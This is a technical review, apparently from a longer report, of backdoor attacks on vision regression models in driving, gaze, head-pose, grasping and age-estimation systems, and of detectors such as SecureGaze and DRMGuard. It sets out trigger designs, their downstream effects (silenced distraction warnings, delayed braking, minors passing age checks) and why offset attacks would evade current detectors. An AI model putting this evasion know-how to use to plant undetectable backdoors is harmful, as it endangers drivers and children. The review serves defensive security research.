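Many newer driving systems output waypoints, the positions the car should pass through in the next few seconds. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a system in which a "world model" predicts the next frames of the camera's video and an action module uses the world model's internal features to plan the waypoints.

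The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet. The attacker adds the rider to the first four frames of a training clip and leaves the next four unchanged. The world model learns from these clips that the rider disappears. The attacker doesn't change any waypoint labels, but the action module plans for an empty road because the world model predicts one.

| Share of training clips poisoned | Rider missing from predicted video | Car plans to drive on | Both |
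|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

Similar objects also triggered the backdoor. The two failures occurred together for 24.6% of riders in blue and 31.4% of yellow bicycles, so an ordinary cyclist might sometimes trigger it.

The size of the test is unclear because an appendix lists only 28 triggered validation clips for the 5% setting, but the percentages in the table don't correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 28. The test for whether the car kept driving is also coarse. In one analysis, Shuai and colleagues counted a plan as unsafe if it ended at least 1.0 units ahead of the car. If the unit is metres, a car that braked hard but hadn't fully stopped would count as a failure. The evaluation was open-loop and used edited video, so it doesn't show how often a car would hit a rider.

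Other recent attacks target systems that combine vision with language. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a backdoored model that plans the attacker's path only when graffiti in the scene and a language cue are both present. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) includes a test on a real vehicle that follows instructions such as going straight slowly and stopping behind a box. The trigger went unrecognised in two cases, which the paper attributes to distance and viewing angle. This attack changes how a system carries out an instruction, so it is only indirect evidence about steering regression.

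Steering models usually learn by imitating recorded human drivers, a method called behavioural cloning. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on such models that leaves the recorded actions correct. The trigger is a change to the image, and the attacker chooses the action it should cause. Checking the steering labels would not reveal this kind of attack on a driving model. However, the correctly labelled attacks on gaze and head pose were weak, and nobody seems to have tried one on a steering angle.

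### Other vehicles as the trigger

A trigger can also be the way another car moves. Trajectory prediction models use the recent positions of nearby road users to predict where they will go next. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) reports that triggers disguised as realistic movements can make backdoored models give false predictions. The output is continuous, like a steering angle, but the input is a set of positions rather than a photograph.

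*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) attacks simulated driving agents that learn from recorded driving and the rewards it earned. Several other vehicles activate the backdoor by following particular paths around the victim's car. The paper argues that this is more practical than altering pixels, because the car's sensors track vehicles more consistently than they capture a small pattern. But an attacker would need to coordinate several cars in traffic.

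*Don't Watch Me* (2022) addresses the risk that ordinary drivers might set off such a backdoor. Its trigger requires a nearby car to make a certain sequence of manoeuvres while in a certain position relative to the victim. In closed-loop simulations, some other cars happened to make similar manoeuvres but were not in the right position to meet the trigger's conditions.

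## What does a shifted output do to the system that acts on it?

A wrong number from a vision model does harm through the software that uses it. That software often can't detect the error, because a steering angle of 3°, a distance of 40 m and an age of 25 are all ordinary values. A classifier gives a score for each class, and a low top score can serve as a rough warning, but a plain regression model outputs only the number. The attacker also chooses the number and can pick a common one, such as "straight ahead" for a gaze model in a car, since drivers mostly look at the road.

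The harm from a shifted output depends on the speeds, margins and thresholds of the system that acts on it, which most backdoor experiments leave out. The examples below on steering, braking, grasping and age are calculations with typical values, not experimental results.

### Steering

Suppose a car's front wheels point *d* radians away from where they should. With a speed of *v* and a distance of *L* between the axles, the car moves sideways in *t* seconds by

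*y* = *v*² · *d* · *t*² / 2*L*

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a steering error of 1° at the road wheels moves a car with axles 2.7 m apart about 1.3 m sideways in the first second if nothing corrects it. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of room on each side, so it would cross the line after about 0.8 seconds. This estimate ignores tyre slip, and a real car would probably drift somewhat less. Some models output the angle of the steering wheel instead, which turns about 15 times as far as the road wheels in a typical car, so an error of 1° in that output moves the car only about 9 cm in the first second.

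In a closed loop, the effect depends on the kind of attack as much as on the size of the error. Suppose the model normally turns the wheels back by *k* degrees for every metre that the car is off centre. Under an offset attack of *δ* degrees, a car on a straight road can settle *δ*/*k* metres from the centre, where this correction cancels the offset. If *δ* = 1°, the car settles half a metre off centre and stays in its lane when *k* = 2, but ends up a metre off and over the line when *k* = 1. Under a constant-target attack, the model outputs the same angle wherever the car is, so the car keeps turning until the trigger leaves the view or somebody intervenes.

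### Braking

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 m/s and 6 m/s², that is 33 m. If a stationary object is 20 m ahead but the depth model outputs 40 m, the car appears to have 7 m to spare when it should have started braking 13 m earlier.

Suppose the software brakes at the last possible moment and the model overestimates every distance by a factor *c*. The car then hits the object at a speed of

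*v* · √(1 − 1/*c*)

If the model doubles every distance, the impact speed is 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Even a 10% overestimate leads to an impact at 6 m/s, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. Braking 5 m early would prevent the collision caused by the 10% overestimate, but would only reduce the impact speed to 13 m/s when distances are doubled.

Some systems brake according to the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the rate at which that distance shrinks. For an object 20 m away that is closing at 20 m/s, the correct result is one second. If a system takes both the distance and the rate from the same depth estimates, doubling every distance also doubles the rate, and the result is still one second. Adding 20 m to every distance leaves the rate unchanged, so the result rises to two seconds. For this kind of system, adding an offset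 is therefore more dangerous than multiplying by a factor, because it can delay braking.

Neither calculation covers the depth attack by Guo and colleagues, which aimed to remove the car ahead from the depth map. The software would then have no car to brake for. Guo and colleagues suggest that this could cause a collision, but they measured depth estimates, not braking.

### Grasping

A gripper that opens to 85 mm has 10 mm to spare on each side of a box 65 mm wide. If the estimated pose is 15 mm too far to one side, a finger comes down on the box. The same error along the length of the box would probably do no harm.

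The ADD test used in research on object pose would accept an error of 15 mm on a box 20 cm across. An attack that caused such an error could spoil every grasp while the model still passed the test.

A grasp tolerates rotation errors better. If the gripper is at an angle *θ* to a box of width *w* and its fingers are *b* wide, it has to open to *w*/cos *θ* + *b* · tan *θ*. With fingers 20 mm wide, the gripper can open far enough at 20°, where it needs 76 mm, but not at 30°, where it needs 87 mm.

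### Age checks and buffer ages

Age-check software can either output a yes or no directly or estimate an age and compare it with a threshold. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) report in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that dedicated yes-or-no classifiers did no better than numerical estimates in tests by the US standards institute NIST.

Age estimates are often a few years off, so operators set the threshold above the legal age. NIST calls this a Challenge-T policy. Anyone whose estimated age is at least *T* passes, and everyone else must provide further proof. Where the legal age is 18, a threshold of 25 is common, which leaves a seven-year buffer, according to Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy*.

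Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* reports NIST's results from November 2026. On visa photographs, the best algorithm for all ages had an average error of 2.3 years, and the best for ages 13 to 17 had one of 1.45 years. Airport photographs, with uneven light and turned heads, are closer to what a shop camera records. On these, the best algorithm estimated 0.2% of underage men and 0.3% of underage women to be 25 or older. Of 61 algorithms, only one kept such errors below 1% for both sexes, every type of photograph and both thresholds tested (25 for a legal age of 18, and 28 for 21).

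The average error is a poor guide to how many children pass an age check, because a few large overestimates and many small errors can produce the same average. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also counted how many people of each age were accepted. In the August 2025 update of their report, the share of 15-year-olds estimated at 25 or older ranged from 0.4% for the best algorithm to 33.6% for the worst. With a threshold of 28, it ranged from 0.1% to 14.1%.

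A higher threshold sends more adults to a further check. The table shows this for one algorithm, cognitec-000, and a legal age of 18. The figures for minors cover ages 13 to 17, with the youngest weighted less. The adult figures weight every age from 18 to 71 equally.

| Threshold | Minors accepted | Adults sent to a further check |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 20.2% |
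| 31 | 0.1% | 26.4% |

Suppose a backdoor adds ten years to the model's age estimate when a 15-year-old wears the trigger. Without a buffer, the threshold would be 18, and three added years would be enough to pass. At a threshold of 25, ten years is only just enough, and the model's ordinary error would make roughly half of the attempts fail. A threshold of 28 would stop most of them.

An attacker who can add ten years to an age estimate can probably add twenty, or train the model to output 35 for every face with the trigger. To stop that with a buffer, an operator would have to ask most adults under 35 for proof of age. Buffers work against accidental errors because large ones are rare, but an attacker can choose how large the error is. NIST's evaluation doesn't measure the effect of disguises, cosmetics or other attempts to deceive the camera, so a good score there isn't evidence that a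 model is free of backdoors.

### Distraction warnings

Every new car sold in the EU must now have a system that warns distracted drivers (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*). The rule has applied to new vehicle types since July 2024 and to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since 7 July 2026, according to *Nová auta v EU dostala dalšího hlídače* (volny.centrum.cz). GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists a UN regulation from March 2026 that is based on the EU rule.

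The technical requirements in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) define a zone that starts 30° below the driver's eye level and excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10° margin around them. The zone typically includes the driver's lap and the lower part of the dashboard. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who looks into this zone for 3.5 seconds. From 20 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. In difficult conditions that the manufacturer has described in advance, both limits may be 1.5 seconds longer. The warning must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration.

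The regulation does not prescribe a method, so some systems may not use a gaze regression model. In one that does, a constant output of "road ahead" would suppress both warnings, because the estimated gaze would never enter the zone. A driver at 100 km/h who looked at a phone for ten seconds would cover 280 m without a warning, whereas a working system would warn the driver after about 100 m. An offset attack would suppress fewer warnings. If the trigger shifted the estimate up by 10°, the system would miss a driver looking 35° down at a screen but still detect one looking 50° down at a phone.

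The car would probably not display a fault warning, because a strip of tape on the driver's cheek does not block the camera. The system must display a failure warning if something blocks the camera for long, but the European Commission's minimum requirement covers only cases where the sensor measures no light.

The approval test could also miss the backdoor. At least one test driver looks at points such as the knees, the gear shifter and the infotainment display, at two ranges of speed. By default, this driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows, whereas Du and colleagues suggest glasses, face masks, scars and freckles as possible triggers. The manufacturer must also submit results from repeated tests with a representative group of drivers. These tests would probably expose a backdoor that reacts to ordinary glasses, but not one that reacts to an unusual pair.

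### Which safeguards would notice

Few systems act on a single output without checks. How well the common checks work depends on whether the output jumps or is always slightly wrong.

| Safeguard | Sudden jump | Small steady offset |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the range of values | Missed if the new value is plausible | Missed |
| Limit on the rate of change | Caught for distance, hard to catch for gaze | Missed |
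| Smoothing over frames | Removed only if it is brief | Missed |
| Independent second sensor | Usually caught | Often missed, but may do little harm |
| Human | Caught if the effect is visible | Often missed |

Limiting how fast the output can change works well for distance. At 20 m/s and 25 frames per second, a stationary object comes 0.8 m closer with each frame, so a jump from 20 m to 40 m between frames is impossible. Eyes can turn 30° in about a tenth of a second, so a limit strict enough to stop an attack on gaze estimation would also reject ordinary glances. For steering, a limit reduces the harm even if it doesn't identify the attack. If the wheels can turn only 1° per second, the car in the steering example moves 0.43 m in the first second instead of 1.3 m.

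All checks for jumps also depend on the trigger appearing while the system is running. Otherwise, there is no earlier correct value to compare with. A driver may put on the tape before starting the car, a patch may already be on the vehicle ahead when it first comes into view, and an age check may use only one photograph.

Smoothing a model's output over time does little to reduce the shift if the trigger stays in view. Suppose the software updates its estimate with each frame by adding 20% of the new output to 80% of the old estimate. At 25 frames per second, the estimate from before the trigger appeared has a weight of less than 1% after one second.

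In the desktop test by Du and colleagues, participants followed a red square that spent two seconds at each corner of a 24-inch monitor, while a webcam took 25 images per second. With the tape on, the gaze estimates stayed close to the attacker's target although the eyes kept moving. Smoothing the estimates would have changed them very little. But this steadiness could reveal the attack, because an attentive driver looks at mirrors and instruments. A program could flag a gaze estimate that hardly moves for a minute. An offset attack would escape this check because its outputs still change as the eyes move.

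Smoothing is more useful against a trigger that works only now and then, but even such a trigger might be enough to silence a distraction warning. Under the EU rule, the warning depends on an uninterrupted look into the zone. The system has to ignore interruptions shorter than a tolerance set by the manufacturer, which may be as low as 50 milliseconds. With a tolerance that short, three wrong frames in a row every three seconds could keep restarting the timer and prevent any warning. A filter that removed such short interruptions would stop this attack.

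A second sensor gives better protection if it measures the same quantity in a different way. Suppose a camera's distance estimates are typically off by 4 m and a radar's by 0.5 m. If the camera gives 40 m and the radar 20 m, the gap is five times what their errors would normally produce, so the software can flag it. It would not flag a 3 m offset in the camera's estimate. But if the software averages the two distances, weighting each by the inverse square of its typical error, the camera gets only 1.5% of the weight and the offset shifts the result by 5 cm.

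A second camera or network is not necessarily an independent check. Both cameras would see the same tape trigger, and two networks trained on the same poisoned images could both learn the backdoor. For driver monitoring, checking whether the car is drifting in its lane would be more independent than estimating head pose from the same image. A robot can check a grasp by measuring the gap between its fingers after they close.

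An attack that makes something happen is much easier to notice than one that prevents something from happening. The 1° steering error produces a sideways acceleration of about a quarter of gravity, which a driver would feel, though a driver who took a second to react would already be over the line. By contrast, a distracted driver is unlikely to notice that a warning failed to sound. A shop assistant might see that a customer looks 15, but an online age check may have nobody watching.

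### Whether the model would signal doubt

Some regression models also output an estimate of their own uncertainty. One method gives the network a second output, *σ*, for the expected size of its error. For an output *o* and a true value *y*, training minimises the average of

(*y* − *o*)² / 2*σ*² + ln *σ*

For a group of images that look alike to the network, the best *σ* is the typical (root-mean-square) error on that group. This suggests that a backdoor could make the model more confident, because training treats the attacker's labels as true values. In two of the four gaze attacks by Du and colleagues, the model's error relative to the attacker's target was smaller than its error relative to the true gaze on clean images. A model with a *σ* output would probably have given a lower uncertainty for these triggered images, although the estimates were about 15° from the true gaze. In the other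 two attacks, the error relative to the target was slightly larger than the clean-image error, so *σ* would have been slightly higher, but probably not enough to stand out.

Uncertainty should rise when the network only half recognises the trigger. If *q* is again the share of similar training images with the target label, the spread of the labels is

|*y* − *y*_T| · √(*q*(1 − *q*))

For a true gaze of 30° and a target of 0°, *σ* is 15° at *q* = 0.5 and 9° at *q* = 0.9, both far above the usual error. A check on *σ* might therefore catch a peeling piece of tape but miss one that the network detects clearly.

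Another method is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. If they all learned from the same poisoned data, they would probably all output the attacker's value. Networks trained on data from separate sources would disagree if only one had the backdoor, but such data is scarce for gaze estimation.

None of the attack results above includes an uncertainty estimate for triggered images, so they do not test these predictions. A supplier who controls training could also train *σ* to stay low whenever the trigger is present.

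## Can a backdoored regression model be recognised before use?

A buyer who has a gaze model's weights and a few thousand trustworthy images can often detect a backdoor that gives every triggered face the same output. In the largest test so far, a detector called SecureGaze flagged 199 of 200 backdoored models, but also 5 of 40 clean ones. It probably can't detect an offset attack, although nobody seems to have tested this. SecureGaze adapts an idea from detectors built for classifiers, but those detectors work poorly on regression models.

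### Searching for a trigger class by class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) treats a trigger as a shortcut. Making a clean street-sign classifier label every sign as a speed limit takes a large change to the images. If the classifier has a backdoor, a small sticker is enough. The tester doesn't know what the sticker looks like but can search for the smallest change that has this effect.

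The search describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the image at that pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The altered image is

*A*(*x*) = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ

For a target class *t*, a program adjusts *m* and Δ over many clean images to minimise

loss(*t*, *f*(*A*(*x*))) + *λ* · |*m*|

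The first term is small if the model puts the altered images in class *t*. The second is the size of the trigger (the sum of the mask's values), weighted by *λ*. The program repeats this for every class and checks whether one class has an unusually small trigger.

Suppose the smallest triggers for five classes cover 15, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, the distances from it are 75, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median of those distances is 10. Wang and colleagues multiply this 10 by 1.4826, a standard correction, and divide each distance by the result. The first class scores 75 / 14.8 ≈ 5.1. A class is suspicious if it scores above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. All six backdoored classifiers in their tests scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2.

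The time needed to check a model grows with the number of classes. Checking a face recognition model with 1,283 people took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that drops unpromising classes early.

### Why this fails when the output is a number

A gaze model outputs continuous angles rather than classes, but a tester could divide them into a grid and search each target in turn. With yaw from −40° to 40° and pitch from −30° to 30° in steps of 5°, the grid would have 17 × 13 = 221 targets. At 12 minutes per search, the time Du and colleagues report for their own method on a gaze model, this would take about 44 hours, which is slow but possible. A body pose model with 34 coordinates would have 10³⁴ targets with just ten values per coordinate, which is too many to search.

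A grid also makes the comparison between targets less useful. If a backdoor makes 0° easy to reach, it probably makes 5° fairly easy too, so the target would stand out less from its neighbours. Even a clean model may produce a common gaze direction more readily than an extreme one.

Du and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to search for the target along with the mask and pattern. This gives one trigger size per model, which the tester must compare with the sizes for other models. They measured how well this comparison works using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

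In the 2025 tests on MPIIFaceGaze, the adapted method had an AUC of 0.385 across four attacks combined. It scored a fairly good 0.828 on WaNet but only 0.002 on the "clean label" attack. An AUC that low means nearly every backdoored model needed a larger change than the clean ones, possibly because this attack puts adversarially altered images into the training data, which can make a model harder to fool with small changes. Reversing the rule would catch the "clean label" attack but miss WaNet.

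The second obstacle is that some detectors look for a small group of neurons that behaves oddly, because a few neurons can carry a backdoor in a classifier. For example, if the trigger makes one neuron in a street-sign classifier add 50 points to the score for "speed limit", and no other class scores above 20, the classifier answers "speed limit" whatever the other neurons do. To force a regression model to give a constant output, a backdoor has to control the whole feature vector.

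Changing one neuron isn't enough to make a gaze model give the same output for every face. Suppose two people are looking at 30° and −10°, and the trigger makes one neuron subtract 30° from the output. The model then outputs 0° and −40°. To output 0° for both, the trigger must also change what the other neurons contribute, by a different amount for each face. Du and colleagues adapted a second detector, FeatureRE, which relies on a backdoor working through a limited set of features. It found no change that brought the outputs for different faces together, and its AUC was 0.506.

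### Length and angle

Du and colleagues looked for a sign of the backdoor in the feature vector as a whole. The product of the feature vector *h* and the last layer's weights *w*ⱼ depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle *α*ⱼ between them:

*y*ⱼ = ‖*w*ⱼ‖ · ‖*h*‖ · cos *α*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ

The weights and the constant *b*ⱼ don't change after training, so if the output is the same for every triggered face, the product of the length of *h* and the cosine must be nearly the same each time.

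To see which of the two stays constant, Du and colleagues compared their variances on triggered and clean images. For a model with *d* outputs, the ratio of angle variance is

RAV = (1/*d*) Σⱼ Var(*α*ⱼ on triggered images) / Var(*α*ⱼ on clean images)

The ratio of norm variance (RNV) is the same comparison for the length ‖*h*‖. The table shows both for the models in the 2024 paper.

| Attack | RAV, gaze (MPIIFaceGaze) | RNV, gaze | RAV, head pose (Biwi) | RNV, head pose |
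|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.043 | 1.450 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Input-aware | 0.049 | 2.571 | 0.0015 | 0.005 |
| "Clean label" | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.0803 | 0.034 |
| WaNet | 0.031 | 0.853 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

In the gaze models, as in the head pose models, the angle varied much less on triggered images, but the length often did not. In two gaze models, the length varied more with the trigger than without it. Du and colleagues explain that the angles in the gaze models with a high RNV were almost exactly 90°, where the cosine is close to zero and the length hardly matters.

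For example, let ‖*w*ⱼ‖ · ‖*h*‖ be 100° and *b*ⱼ be zero. If the angle between *w*ⱼ and *h* ranges from 73° to 107° on clean faces, the outputs range from 29° to −29°. If the trigger narrows the angle's range to between 89° and 91°, the outputs lie within 1.7° of zero, and doubling the length of *h* would widen this to 3.5°.

A low RAV is not very surprising, because it follows almost directly from the outputs being nearly constant. A tester has no triggered images, so they can't measure it on a suspect model, but they can search for a small change to the images that makes the RAV low.

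### The search

Du and colleagues built this search into DRMGuard in 2024 and SecureGaze in 2025. The two detectors use the same formula and the same main settings for gaze, so their results are evidence about one method.

A small neural network called the generator takes an image *x* and outputs an altered image *x*′. Because it can alter each face differently, it can imitate triggers such as a warp, which a single mask and pattern can't. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

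*λ*₁ · *V* + *λ*₂ · RAV + *C*

- *V* is the variance of the model's outputs on the altered images, averaged over the outputs. It is low if every face gives the same answer.
- RAV is the ratio above, with the altered images in place of the triggered ones.
- *C* is the average total change to an image's pixel values, which keeps the alteration small.

The formula doesn't specify a target, so the generator can settle on any value that the outputs easily collapse to. In a backdoored model, this should be the attacker's target. For all four attacks in the 2024 paper, the average output on the altered images was close to the real target, so a tester can also use the method to estimate the target. The same approach worked less well on classifiers, where a version without the RAV term found 7 of 10 backdoored models, with no false alarms among 10 clean ones.

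The detector doesn't work without the RAV term, even though *V* already rewards identical outputs. When Du and colleagues removed the term, the generator mainly kept its changes small and failed to bring the outputs together. The detector flags a model as backdoored when the change is small, so it flagged every clean model too.

### Keeping the search away from the eyes

Spoiling the image around the eyes easily makes even a clean gaze model give the same answer for everyone. The eyes cover few pixels, so the change is small and the model looks backdoored. Du and colleagues saw this problem in a model whose trigger was a red square in the corner. The generator altered the eyes and did not reproduce the square.

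They fixed this with a sensitivity map. For each pixel, a program calculates how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change there, and rescales the results to values *s* between 0 and just under 1. If *M*(*x*) is the image the generator proposes, the model receives

*x*′ = (1 − *s*) · *M*(*x*) + *s* · *x*

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the generator proposes 200. The pixel becomes 110 near the eye, where *s* might be 0.9, and 190 in the background, where *s* might be 0.1. Without the map, DRMGuard flagged all ten clean models in the 2024 test as backdoored.

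The map could make a trigger on the eyes harder to find, because it weakens the generator's changes there. The detector found warps and other triggers that affect the whole face, but Du and colleagues report no test with a trigger confined to the eye area, such as glasses.

### Where to set the threshold

After the search, the detector flags the model if *C* is less than *ε* times the total pixel value of the brightest reference image. Du and colleagues set *ε* to 0.03 by running the search on ten clean gaze models and taking the mean of *C* minus two standard deviations.

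If *C* is normally distributed, as they assume, only about 2% of clean models should fall below this threshold. In their tests, 3 of 20 clean models did on MPIIFaceGaze and 2 of 20 on GazeCapture. Ten models are too few to estimate a spread reliably, so the threshold is probably too high.

A buyer can't easily correct the threshold. Du and colleagues trained their ten clean models on the full training set, and a buyer who could do the same would have little need for the suspect model. Most buyers would have to use the published threshold, which may not suit their task. The only threshold given in the 2024 paper is 0.03, and its detector missed 3 of 10 backdoored models on the Pandora head pose dataset. In 2025, Du and colleagues used 0.05 for head pose and the detector found all 20, so the higher threshold may account for the improvement.

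Large triggers are another weakness, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. If the pixel values in the brightest image average 60% of the maximum, the threshold corresponds to changing a square of about 30 by 30 pixels from black to white in a 224 by 224 image. The experiments used a red square of 20 by 20 pixels. A much larger trigger might push *C* above the threshold, though the search may find a smaller change that works just as well. For one face classifier, Wang and colleagues found a working trigger less than a tenth the size of the attacker's.

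### How well it works

The table lists the main tests of both versions.

| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, MPIIFaceGaze, five attacks | 100 of 100 | 3 of 20 |
| 2025, GazeCapture, five attacks | 99 of 100 | 2 of 20 |
| 2025, XGaze | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2025, Biwi (head pose) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2025, Pandora (head pose) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
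| 2024, MPIIFaceGaze, larger set | 29 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| 2024, MPIIFaceGaze, MobileNet | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2024, ColumbiaGaze | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 2024, Biwi (head pose) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2024, Pandora (head pose) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

For the first two rows, Du and colleagues report average accuracies of 92.5% and 94.5%. Each average includes the same 20 clean models once per attack. The AUC over four of the attacks was 0.998 on MPIIFaceGaze and 0.986 on GazeCapture, far higher than for the adapted classifier methods. The AUC on MPIIFaceGaze is high enough that a better threshold would have avoided nearly all the errors on that dataset.

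The 200 backdoored models cover only ten combinations of attack and dataset. The 20 models in each combination were trained on the same data, with different initial weights and image order. The model that responds to white tape on a real face isn't among the 200. Du and colleagues report how well they repaired that model, but not whether the detector flagged it.

On ColumbiaGaze, DRMGuard correctly classified only 14 of 20 models (70%). The paper doesn't explain why, but the small reference set may be a cause. The dataset has only 5,880 images, so the reference set had about 590, compared with 4,500 for MPIIFaceGaze. With fewer images, a small change is more likely to work on all of them by chance, even in a clean model. Halving the MPIIFaceGaze reference set raised false alarms from 3 in 20 to 4 in 20, which fits this explanation but is too small a difference to confirm it. The 2025 paper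 doesn't include ColumbiaGaze.

The results also depend on the weight *λ*₂. On MPIIFaceGaze, the detector flagged 3 of 20 clean models when *λ*₂ was 800 or 1,000, but 11 of 20 when it was 600. Du and colleagues used 100 for head pose. A tester with a new kind of model would need clean examples to find a suitable weight, as they would for the threshold.

Du and colleagues suggest changing the weights during the search to reduce errors, but they seem to have the causes of the errors reversed. They attribute missed backdoors to searches that focus on keeping the change small, and false alarms to searches that neglect its size. Yet their rule flags a model when the change is small, so focusing on small changes should cause false alarms, as it did in their experiment without the RAV term.

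The test takes about 12 minutes and 10 GB of memory on a desktop graphics card, and the buyer has to run it only once.

### What an alarm is worth

If backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it finds almost every backdoored model. The real share of gaze models with a backdoor is unknown, but suppose it is 1 in 100. Out of 10,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor and 9,900 would be clean. A detector that finds all 100 but also flags 3 in 20 clean models, as on MPIIFaceGaze, would raise 100 true alarms and 1,485 false ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be true.

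This percentage is uncertain because the false-alarm rate was measured on only 20 clean models. Three false alarms in 20 are compatible with an actual rate from about 3% to 38%. At the lower rate, 24% of the alarms would be true, and at the higher rate, 3% would be. The percentage also depends on where the models come from. If 1 in 10 had a backdoor, for instance because they came from an untrustworthy supplier, 43% of the alarms would be true at the measured false-alarm rate.

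A second test would help a lot if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates, about 31% of the models that failed both tests would have a backdoor, compared with 6% of those that failed the first. Running the same search again would help less because it would probably produce many of the same errors.

A pass is much more informative than an alarm. If the detector misses 1 backdoored model in 200, only about 1 in 17,000 of the models it passes would have a backdoor, compared with 1 in 100 before the test. But this holds only if real attacks resemble those in the experiments.

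### Attacks that don't collapse the output

An attacker who knows about the detector might be able to train a backdoored model that is harder to recognise. When Du and colleagues trained WaNet models to keep the RAV close to 1, the detector's accuracy fell to 67.5%, but the attack also became less accurate, with its error rising from 1.5° to 10.8°.

In that test, the attacker still wanted a constant output, which conflicts with a high RAV. An offset attack involves no such conflict. Adding the same number to every output leaves the variance unchanged:

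Var(*y* + *δ*) = Var(*y*)

The spread of the angles hardly changes either. In the example above, clean angles ranged from 73° to 107°. If a trigger adds 10° to every output and the length stays the same, they range from 67° to 101°, so the RAV is still about 1. The attacker's trigger lowers neither of the first two terms in the search, so reconstructing it does not help the generator. Unless the search happens to detect some other change the backdoor makes to the model, the detector should flag these models about as often as clean ones.

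This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. *6DAttack*, in which the attacker shifts object poses by an offset, evaluates retraining on clean data as a defence but reports no test of a detector.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of which other attacks the search could find. Multiplying every output by *c* multiplies the variance by *c*². The table assumes that each attack works perfectly.

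| Target output | Variance on triggered images, relative to clean ones |
|---|---|
| One gaze direction for everyone | 0 |
| One set of body keypoints for everyone | 0 |
| True crowd count times 0.2 | 0.04 |
| True object position plus a fixed offset | 1 |
| Depth map with one car removed | Close to 1 |
| True crowd count times 3 | 9 |

The search might detect a backdoor that divides crowd counts by five, but nothing in its design would lead it to one that triples them. Applying it to crowd counts and depth maps would also require redefining the RAV, because those networks don't compute their output from a single feature vector.

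A tester could look for offsets with a different search. It would try to find a small change that moves the output by the same amount for every face, by minimising

Var(*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*))

while requiring the average shift to be at least, say, 5°. Without this requirement, leaving the images unchanged would be a perfect solution. A clean model might also allow such shifts, for example if the generator moved the pupils slightly, so the tester would need a new sensitivity map and threshold. Detectors that look for a few odd neurons might also be more useful here, because one neuron is enough to add a constant to the output. Nobody appears to have tried either approach.

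Li and colleagues' defence for their pricing model could find an offset because it looks for wrong answers instead of identical ones, but it relies on an oracle, which doesn't exist for photographs. Li and colleagues add that a tester without the training data would have to start the search from random points. The search could then miss a backdoor confined to a small region unless it used very many starting points, which would take a lot of computation.

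### Outside tests and newer detectors

No independent group seems to have repeated the detection experiments by Du and colleagues. The closest work is *Follow My Eyes*, which adapted SecureGaze to models that predict scanpaths. Its attacks are designed not to produce a fixed output, which would be easy to detect.

In one attack, the model predicts a search for a knife instead of the object named in the query. The false training labels come from a clean model asked to find a knife in the same picture, so they differ from scene to scene. In the other, the predicted path still leads to the right object but includes two extra stops that lengthen the search, much like an offset attack on the viewing time. This second attack succeeded on up to 93.5% of triggered inputs with 2.5% of the training data poisoned.

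None of five defences, including SecureGaze, removed these backdoors from scanpath models while keeping the models usable. This fits the argument about offsets but doesn't show whether the backdoors can be detected. SecureGaze may also have become less effective when adapted to scanpath models, which take a text query as well as an image and output a sequence.

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that most papers test one to three types of model. Du and colleagues used three in 2024 and mainly one in 2025. The three backdoors missed on MobileNet show that the choice of model can matter, particularly for cars and phones, which often run small networks.

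Newer detectors for other models might be adaptable. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches broad families of possible triggers for one with a high attack success rate, and reports almost perfect detection. The method needs only the model's outputs on images, so a buyer could use it without access to the weights. For a gaze model, the tester would first have to define success by choosing a tolerance and searching over possible targets. The target could be an offset or a constant, so the search might find attacks that SecureGaze can't, but there seem to be no results for regression models yet.

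## Can the backdoor be removed, or caught in the data or in operation?

A short round of further training removes most of a backdoor's effect from gaze and head pose models. Similar training has failed on object pose and depth models, though those tests used different triggers, targets and measures. Developers can also look for poisoned images before training, or check camera images during operation, but these methods mostly come from classification and are hard to adapt to these models.

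### Teaching the model to ignore the trigger

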